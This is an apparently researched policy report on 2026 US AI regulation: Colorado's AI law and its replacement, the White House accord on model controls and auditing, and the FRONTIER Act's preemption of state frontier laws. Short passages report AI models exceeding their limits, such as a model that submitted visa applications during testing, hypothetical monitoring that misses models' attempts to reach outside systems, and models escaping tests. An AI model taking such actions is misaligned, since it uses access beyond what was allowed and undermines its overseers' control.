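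The Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Its case was narrower than xAI's. The Justice Department (2026) said the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies correct for unintended differences between groups while exempting systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

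In its announcement, the department did not claim that federal law preempted the act, although Trump had suggested preemption as one of the grounds in his order. The argument it did make would not work against SB 53, which requires nothing that depends on race or sex.

No judge has ruled on the merits of the case. Three days after the department intervened, xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge agreed. Under the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), the state would not enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's future request for an injunction. Weiser gave up little by agreeing, because his office had not begun writing the rules it needed to enforce the act, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

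### The replacement

Legislators introduced the working group's bill, Senate Bill 26-189, late in the session and passed it by a combined vote of 91 to 7. Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) compares it with the act it replaced.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
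| Technology covered | AI systems that are a significant factor in a decision | Any automated system that "materially influences" a decision |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Annual impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |
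| Start date | June 30, 2026, after postponements | January 1, 2027 |

The new law requires a business to give notice when it uses an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role and let the person correct wrong data. The person can also ask for a review by a human with authority to overturn the result, where that is commercially reasonable.

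TSS Colorado's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) describes someone the bill might help. Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian, applied for jobs as a science writer at 60 and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience. She testified that the bill was "not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case. The 2024 act would have gone further by requiring employers to check, before anyone complained, whether their software was screening out older applicants.

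Companies are still liable under Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws, and the replacement law lets courts divide fault between the developer and the business that used its product. In its July proposal, seven weeks after the signing, the FTC used the replacement law as its main example of a statute that federal law might preempt, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination by its customers. Marmor and colleagues note that the law protects developers whose customers use a product in ways it was not sold for, which answers part of the FTC's objection.

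The lawsuit is also still open. Colorado adopted its final rules in November, which gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI files, Colorado cannot enforce the new law on January 1.

### How much of the retreat was Washington's doing

Squire Patton Boggs attributed the effort to replace the act partly to pressure from the Trump administration, but the dates limit how much that pressure can explain. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised a revision when Joe Biden was president, and Polis's working group began before Trump signed the order. When the group published its framework on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, it had already proposed narrowing the act and moving the start date to January 2027. Wilson (2026), in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*, reports that Polis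 wanted the law reworked from the moment he signed it.

The revision that passed also differs from the one he and the others had promised. In their 2024 letter, they proposed a narrower definition of AI, but the new definition is broader and could cover even a program that checks whether an answer falls within a set range. They had wanted people to take complaints to the attorney general, but the new law lets people ask the business for human review. Lawmakers writing a bill to satisfy the federal government would probably not have kept these burdens on business.

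Federal pressure better explains other details. The 2024 letter did not propose dropping the exemption for diversity programs. The Justice Department attacked that exemption in April, and legislators left it out in May. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) noted the omission. Legislators also removed the duty of reasonable care, the provision that both lawsuits relied on most, although business groups had their own reasons for wanting it gone.

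The lawsuits may also have helped pass the bill, which Rodriguez described as one "that nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with". Earlier attempts to replace the act had failed, even though the governor wanted a replacement. After April 27, the act's defenders knew that it would not be enforceable that summer whether or not they compromised, so they had less to gain by holding out. However, the session was about to end and the act was due to take effect in June, and those deadlines might have forced a deal without any lawsuit.

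Colorado would very likely have weakened its law even without the executive order. The order and the lawsuits probably made the compromise easier to reach and led to the removal of the diversity exemption.

### Utah

In Utah the White House intervened before there was a law to challenge. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who later objected to a three-year federal override at the December 2026 panel in Washington, introduced House Bill 286 (HB 286), which was similar to SB 53. The White House sent legislators a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate.

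In that letter, the administration rejected Fiefia's whole bill, which left him nothing to negotiate, even though he had started from roughly California's model. Hochul had accepted a frontier safety law in New York once legislators rewrote it on that model.

The letter probably mattered more in Utah than the order did in Colorado. Strictness is a poor explanation for HB 286's defeat, because the bill resembled a law that Anthropic had endorsed and the largest developers were already following. Republicans control Utah's legislature, and ignoring a Republican president's flat opposition is politically risky for them. State legislatures drop many bills for reasons that never become public, though, and one case is not enough to establish that the letter was decisive.

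Fiefia then won a seat in the state Senate, the chamber where his bill had died. His win suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI safety and keep a political career. It is weak evidence that voters liked the bill, because they choose state senators for many reasons. He can now reintroduce the bill as a senator.

### The states that went ahead

Outside Colorado and Utah, legislators mostly continued to pursue AI regulation. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24 percent from the previous year.

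New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois added its own frontier law in July. Connecticut's CART Act, an AI law on a different subject, began to take effect on October 1, 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Connecticut employers must now disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff when they file the advance notice that federal law requires.

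Governors with national ambitions may even gain from a fight with Trump. In September, Governor Pritzker, a possible presidential candidate, promoted the Illinois law by mocking Trump's view that the only AI guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. Newsom, another likely candidate, complained that Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel" when he announced his own AI order that week. A White House letter would probably not deter either of them.

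### Does the order confine state laws to Democratic states?

Republican-governed states have still passed some AI laws despite the order. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) lists chatbot safety laws in Republican-governed Georgia and Nebraska, as well as in New York and Oregon. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) also includes Idaho among the states that regulate chatbots. Many of these laws protect children, and Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding the states on that subject, so Republican legislators could pass them without openly defying him.

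Texas has a broader AI law, in force since January 2026. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), the first draft, from December 2024, resembled Colorado's act, but the final version was much narrower. Texas legislators passed it months before the December 2025 order, so Republican caution about broad AI laws predates the order.

Frontier safety laws have so far divided by party. Democrats govern all three states that have one, and Massachusetts, which may be next. Utah is the only Republican state where a close copy of SB 53 is known to have reached the second chamber, and it failed there after the White House objected. A letter from the leader of the legislators' own party stopped the bill. The executive order itself had little to do with this. Its lawsuits, lists and funding conditions apply to laws that states have already passed, and the administration has not used any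 of them against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

That kind of White House pressure has less reach after the November 2026 elections. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Few of these winners will care whether the White House calls a bill unfixable, although a Democratic governor may want a weaker AI law for his own reasons, as Polis did in Colorado.

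If Republican states were kept from passing frontier laws, they would still get the main effects of other states' laws, because developers apply one safety framework nationwide. They would mainly miss the incident reports. From January 2027, a developer whose model helps cause a catastrophe in Salt Lake City will have to inform California, New York and Illinois within days, but no frontier safety law will require it to inform Utah.

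## The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies

Executive Order 14365 directed federal agencies to oppose state AI laws but imposed no safety duties on developers. In 2026 the administration turned to voluntary arrangements. Developers can let federal experts test new models before release, and six companies have promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors.

### Early access for federal testers

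The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, as Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) describes, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, the Trump administration announced agreements with several leading developers, according to EY, a consulting firm. CAISI can evaluate their models before release and receive information about them afterward. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model that tests badly.

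The administration also considered a 90-day government review of new models, in a draft executive order that Politico published on May 22. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. It isn't clear that the earlier draft would have required developers to submit models.

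The administration then kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their tests classified but publish the level of computing or capability that triggers a review. California's SB 53 has a public threshold of 10^26 operations, so anyone can tell roughly which models it covers.

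### Six companies and four promises

The accord began at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, where Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg later sent draft principles to other executives, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped recruit their companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

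On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the one-page result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is his preferred name for AI.) Zuckerberg and Huang signed it too, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four steps that each company promised to take:

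1. **Controls.** The company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It will concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Employees will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
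4. **A board committee.** Independent directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not the law required it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while Johnson called it "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson's description is closer to the accord's legal status. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no federal requirement or penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

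Companies can also decline to sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. Developers can't opt out of SB 53, which applies to anyone who trains a large enough model.

### An overseer, a task force and some deadlines

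At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a smaller body, a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

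Trump told the force, which is not a regulator, to keep the United States ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious groups and others. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for working out the government's role, so its conclusions are due in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

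The force soon took up incident reporting, which the accord does not cover. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the force's first action. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Michael is now building a system for developers to alert the government to hacks, breaches and other failures. The force is supposed to work within existing federal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, so the system will probably depend on companies' cooperation.

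California could still make such a system binding on companies that chose it, by accepting it as a substitute for SB 53's incident reporting rules.

On December 3 the force met the six companies, which agreed to dates for some of their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
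| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). The auditors have no deadline, and no company appears to have published an audit under the accord by December 6.

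### How the accord compares with the state laws

| | White House accord | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous capabilities | Yes, in general terms | Developers must describe them in a framework and follow it |
| Internal team to check the controls | Yes | No separate duty |
| Outside audit | Yes, with no completion date | Illinois only, every year from 2028 |
| Independent board committee | Yes | No |
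| Public safety framework | No | All three states |
| Public report on each new model | No | All three states |
| Incident reports to the government | No, though the task force plans a system | All three states |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | California and Illinois |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

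Unlike the state laws, the accord requires a board committee, and its audits should begin earlier than Illinois's. But the companies did not promise to publish anything. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to reach outside systems. Under the accord, the auditor would tell the board committee, which is supposed to have the problem fixed, and the public may never find out. If the developer had promised effective monitoring in the framework that Illinois will require, the auditor would have to explain the failure in a report. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary, and the state could seek a fine.

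The accord's audit standard is also loose. An auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what its controls are meant to do. A developer with modest controls that work could therefore pass, just as a developer with a vague framework can comply with SB 53.

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the accord only calls for them to be independent. Avani Desai calls this part of the deal a giant loophole (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*), though she has a commercial interest because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers it an advantage that companies can choose an auditor without a government license, since licensing can be slow and rigid. That could help while few firms know how to audit a frontier model, but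 it also lets a developer choose a lenient auditor.

### Does it spread state rules or compete with them?

The accord mostly repeats what the companies were already doing. The Associated Press, in CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that they already took some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic's policy provided for outside review, and the leading companies had committed to independent evaluations after the summer's break-ins. The accord could change more at OpenAI, whose framework says only that the company "may solicit" outside advice.

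There is little evidence that state laws shaped the accord. Illinois had required audits two months earlier, so the companies knew the idea, but reporting traces the accord to Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson. In June OpenAI, one of the signers, had published a blueprint that would have written recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology describes. The accord contains none of the public reporting that is central to those laws.

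The accord will also make the effect of Illinois's law even harder to measure, because the six companies that signed it plan to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires them to. An increase in auditing in 2028 would be better evidence that the law had an effect if it came from companies that did not sign, or if auditors started publishing reports that the accord let companies keep private.

The accord doesn't compete with state law legally, and a developer sued in Illinois could not cite it as a defense, but it might compete politically. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A state legislator who opposes a new law can now argue that the companies are already hiring auditors. Supporters of the law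 can answer that the same companies signed a statement accepting that the steps might become law.

### The case for self-regulation

Trump's first reason is the growth of AI. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He also described AI as a race with China with no second place. Clayton argued against pausing development because other countries are still working on AI, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported.

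Competition with China is a better argument against a pause than against the state laws. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training or delay a release, and writing a framework costs very little compared with building a frontier model. The argument is stronger against rules like the 120-day reviews proposed in Massachusetts, which would take up safety experts' time.

Trump also argues that existing law is enough, because "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that." The June order directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI, and the Justice Department's new task force will write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Good controls might earn a company some leniency. But prosecutors mostly act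 after the harm, and federal hacking law generally punishes people who meant to break in, so it fits a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank much better than a developer whose model escapes from a test.

A stronger argument for the accord, though not one Trump made, is that developers understand their systems better than any regulator and that detailed rules could soon be out of date. SB 53 follows the same reasoning in letting each developer write its own framework, but California can fine a company that doesn't follow it.

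### Can anyone enforce it?

Critics focus on this weakness. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation, arguing that competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on others. Trump expects the signers to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, but the accord gives no company the right to inspect a competitor's controls.

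The Cato Institute argues that the accord can be enforced because the FTC can punish companies for deceiving the public, so a developer that breaks a public promise may face a federal case. This would work for promises that are easy to check. The commission could probably act if a company announced in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Ferguson would also have to decide whether to bring the case while helping to lead the task force that is supposed to make the accord succeed.

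State officials have a similar power and fewer reasons not to use it. SB 53 bars large developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so California could seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company lied about its audit results on biological weapons. That rule would not let the state penalize a company that openly abandoned the accord.

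## The federal bills of 2026: replacing state laws or building on them

The White House accord has no legal force, so any federal rule that displaces the state laws still has to come from Congress. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to block those laws without offering anything to replace them. The main proposals of 2026 combined an override of state laws with various federal policies, and by November the House was debating whether stricter state laws should remain in force.

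### From the White House framework to a House draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework seeking the "minimally burdensome national standard" Trump had called for in his December order. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, along with their zoning laws and rules for their own use of AI. The White House opposed creating a federal agency to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards.

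The framework proposed some federal protections, mostly for children, victims of scams and people whose voices or faces AI imitates. For frontier developers, the result would have been much the same as under the 2025 moratorium, since no existing agency sets safety rules for their models. Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat that moratorium because Congress had not yet protected children, was by then leading a bill that paired such protections with preemption.

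Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI.

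*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a list, published by Trahan's office, of what the draft would preempt. The list included California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI is fighting in court, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

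Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Opponents included the AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, opposed the three-year freeze and predicted that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

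That fear was reasonable, because rules about using a model are hard to separate from rules about developing it. Suppose a state fined companies whose chatbots give users instructions for self-harm. The state would call this a rule about use, but a company would comply mainly by changing how it trains the model, and could argue in court that the law regulates development.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the safety provisions were the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but he judged the draft harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

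### The FRONTIER Act

If filed as one bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors split it up and put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. They also narrowed the preemption of state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that persuaded Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticized the June draft, to back the new bill.

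Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts their developers by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
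| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Much of this comes from state law. The definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, follows SB 53, as do the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The 72-hour deadline and the register match New York's and Illinois's. The audit follows Illinois's in nearly every detail, including the rules on the auditor's independence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already linked the June draft to the same three laws.

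The states therefore influenced the federal bill, whether or not it becomes law. Companies and legislators turned state pollution rules into federal ones in the same way, but this bill's sponsors also wanted to stop the states they had copied from legislating in the same field.

The bill goes further than the state laws in several places. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas under SB 53 each company decides what to promise in its framework. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. Some of the summer's break-ins might have had to be reported under this rule, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

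Unlike Illinois's auditors, the licensed organizations would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the company's safeguards. They would report at least every six months. A developer could pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework and still fail this assessment.

Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the secretary makes a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws allows officials to stop a model.

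### The areas closed to the states

Section 9 of the bill would prevent states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- **Risk transparency.** This covers what a developer must disclose about its safety practices, its tests for catastrophic risk, and features of a model that bear on such risk.
- **Outside audits and verification.** This covers any assessment by a third party of how a developer handles catastrophic risk. It includes requirements to register or get approval in connection with developing or releasing a model.
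- **Incident reporting.** This covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents.

Under the savings clauses, states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. But state rules for AI users could not impose duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models.

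Because the main clause uses the word "new", someone defending SB 53 could argue that the clause doesn't cover its duties, which California imposed before Congress acted. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, also describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws". However, the sponsors wrote that the clause "is aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A court would probably follow that reading, but it wouldn't have to, because the summary isn't part of the statute.

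The areas closed to states are also wider than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 refers to "an AI model" with no computing threshold. A state could not require disclosure of catastrophic risks from a model trained with half that much computing, and no federal rule would require it either. The Under Secretary could raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, neither level of government could respond without a new act of Congress.

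A much stricter kind of state law might escape preemption. New York's original ban on releasing dangerous models was not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, so Section 9 doesn't clearly forbid it. A developer would argue that such a ban is implicitly preempted because it obstructs the federal system. It would have a decent case, since Congress would have given the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend models.

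### What would be left of the three state laws

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with floor preemption. It would override weaker state laws "to create a federal floor" and let more protective ones stand. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released the full text. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues.

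The table applies both versions to the state laws. Its last column assumes that the federal duties stay as they were in July and that a court would compare them with state law one duty at a time.

| State rule | July text | Floor version |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (all three) | Overridden | Largely overlaps with the federal duty, but stands for companies that only the states cover |
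| Report on each new model (all three) | Mostly overridden | Largely overlaps with the federal duty |
| Report incidents within 15 days (California) | Overridden | Overridden, because 72 hours is stricter |
| Report incidents within 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Overridden | Same deadline, but a narrower list of incidents |
| Register large developers (New York, Illinois) | Probably overridden | Overlaps with the federal register |
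| Annual compliance audit (Illinois) | Overridden | Nearly identical to the federal audit |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Stands | Stands |

The July text would leave little of SB 53 in force except its whistleblower rules, which would become more important. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's attorney general could still use the state's general consumer protection laws against a company that lied about safety.

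New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so almost none of it would remain in force. The state's regulators would keep their power to write rules, but those rules could cover very little. Illinois's law would lose its audit requirement, its main addition to the other two laws, but keep its whistleblower protections.

In exchange, a state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports that developers sent to the federal government, and could sue under federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer in breach for ten days could face $10 million, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. Utah and Georgia, which have no frontier law and now get no reports, could also opt in. For people in most states, even the July text would offer more protection than they have today.

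Under the floor version, each state would keep any requirements that went further than federal law. At first that might not be much, because the federal incident definition is broader than any of the three states' and its deadline is at least as short. The floor would matter more for future state laws. Massachusetts could require public risk reviews every 120 days, which the July text would forbid. California could act on the recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers that Newsom's government published on November 18 (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

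Timing is another difference. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so under the usual rule it would take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until a year later. If a company weakened or ignored its framework during that year, California could not penalize it under SB 53, and the federal government would not yet have a rule to enforce. A floor could close this gap if the text made clear that a state duty counts as more protective than a federal duty that hasn't started.

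The preemption in the July bill would also be permanent, whereas the freeze in the June draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia's December objection to a three-year override applies to the June draft and would apply more strongly to the July bill.

### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

Under a federal floor, someone would have to compare federal and state laws, but the published summaries don't specify who. Before the December 1 panel in Washington, Broadband Breakfast asked who would do this and whether any such test would satisfy the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the civil liberties group on the panel.

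Sometimes it is obvious which law is more protective, as when one sets a deadline of 72 hours and the other 15 days. Definitions of a large developer are harder to compare. A startup with $100 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending would need a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need one under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. Neither law is more protective in every case. The sensible result is for the state rule to survive for the second company, but a judge could reach it only if Congress wrote the test to apply to each duty and company separately.

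For car emissions, Congress chose to compare California's standards with federal ones as a whole, so one weaker limit doesn't invalidate the rest. Applied to AI, that approach might let SB 53 keep its 15-day deadline because its whistleblower rules go further than federal law. It would also make the survival of an entire state law depend on a single judgment.

Who applies the test matters as much as the test itself. If the Commerce Department decided, a president who disliked state AI laws could have it find them all less protective. The Environmental Protection Agency's view of California's car waivers has similarly changed with each administration. If courts decided, a developer could raise the question as a defense whenever a state sued. The 203 lawmakers' warning about companies using preemption in court applies here too, although they were objecting to a different clause.

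Companies could also dispute what counts as more protective. OpenAI complained that the Massachusetts reviews would delay defensive cybersecurity models, which implies that a stricter review can make people less safe. On that basis, a developer could ask a court to treat the stricter review as the weaker rule. Similarly, a state that required fuller publication of test results might give attackers useful information. Congress could avoid most of these arguments by defining a more protective law as one that requires more testing, disclosure or oversight than federal law does, so that judges would not have to predict its effects.

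### Two bills that leave the states alone

Two other proposals would set federal rules without overriding stricter state ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day Trahan released her rewrite. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support is notable because the White House had called a milder Utah bill "unfixable" nine months earlier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) adds that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies,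 though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer. That is stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers release models and gives the government power to intervene afterward.

### The industry's case for one rule

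Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes the July bill as a uniform national standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations". Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued more broadly on December 1 that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most and that some services may withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard (Keith).

That argument is weak for this bill, since small businesses don't train frontier models and one set of practices satisfies all three state laws. A better argument is that states could keep adding requirements under a federal floor, as Illinois has already done with the laws it copied. Developers would then have to follow federal law plus whatever the most demanding state legislature required.

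Supporters of the July text can also argue that the states get a good trade. The states would give up the power to require fairly modest paperwork, and the country would get minimum standards, adequacy reviews and a federal power to stop a model. Catastrophic risks cross state lines, and even Fiefia wants the federal government to handle them. If the federal rules are strong enough, additional rules from each state would add cost but little safety.

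Anthropic has taken a similar position in its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require testing, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews, and would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, which is harder than issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

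### The states' case for a floor

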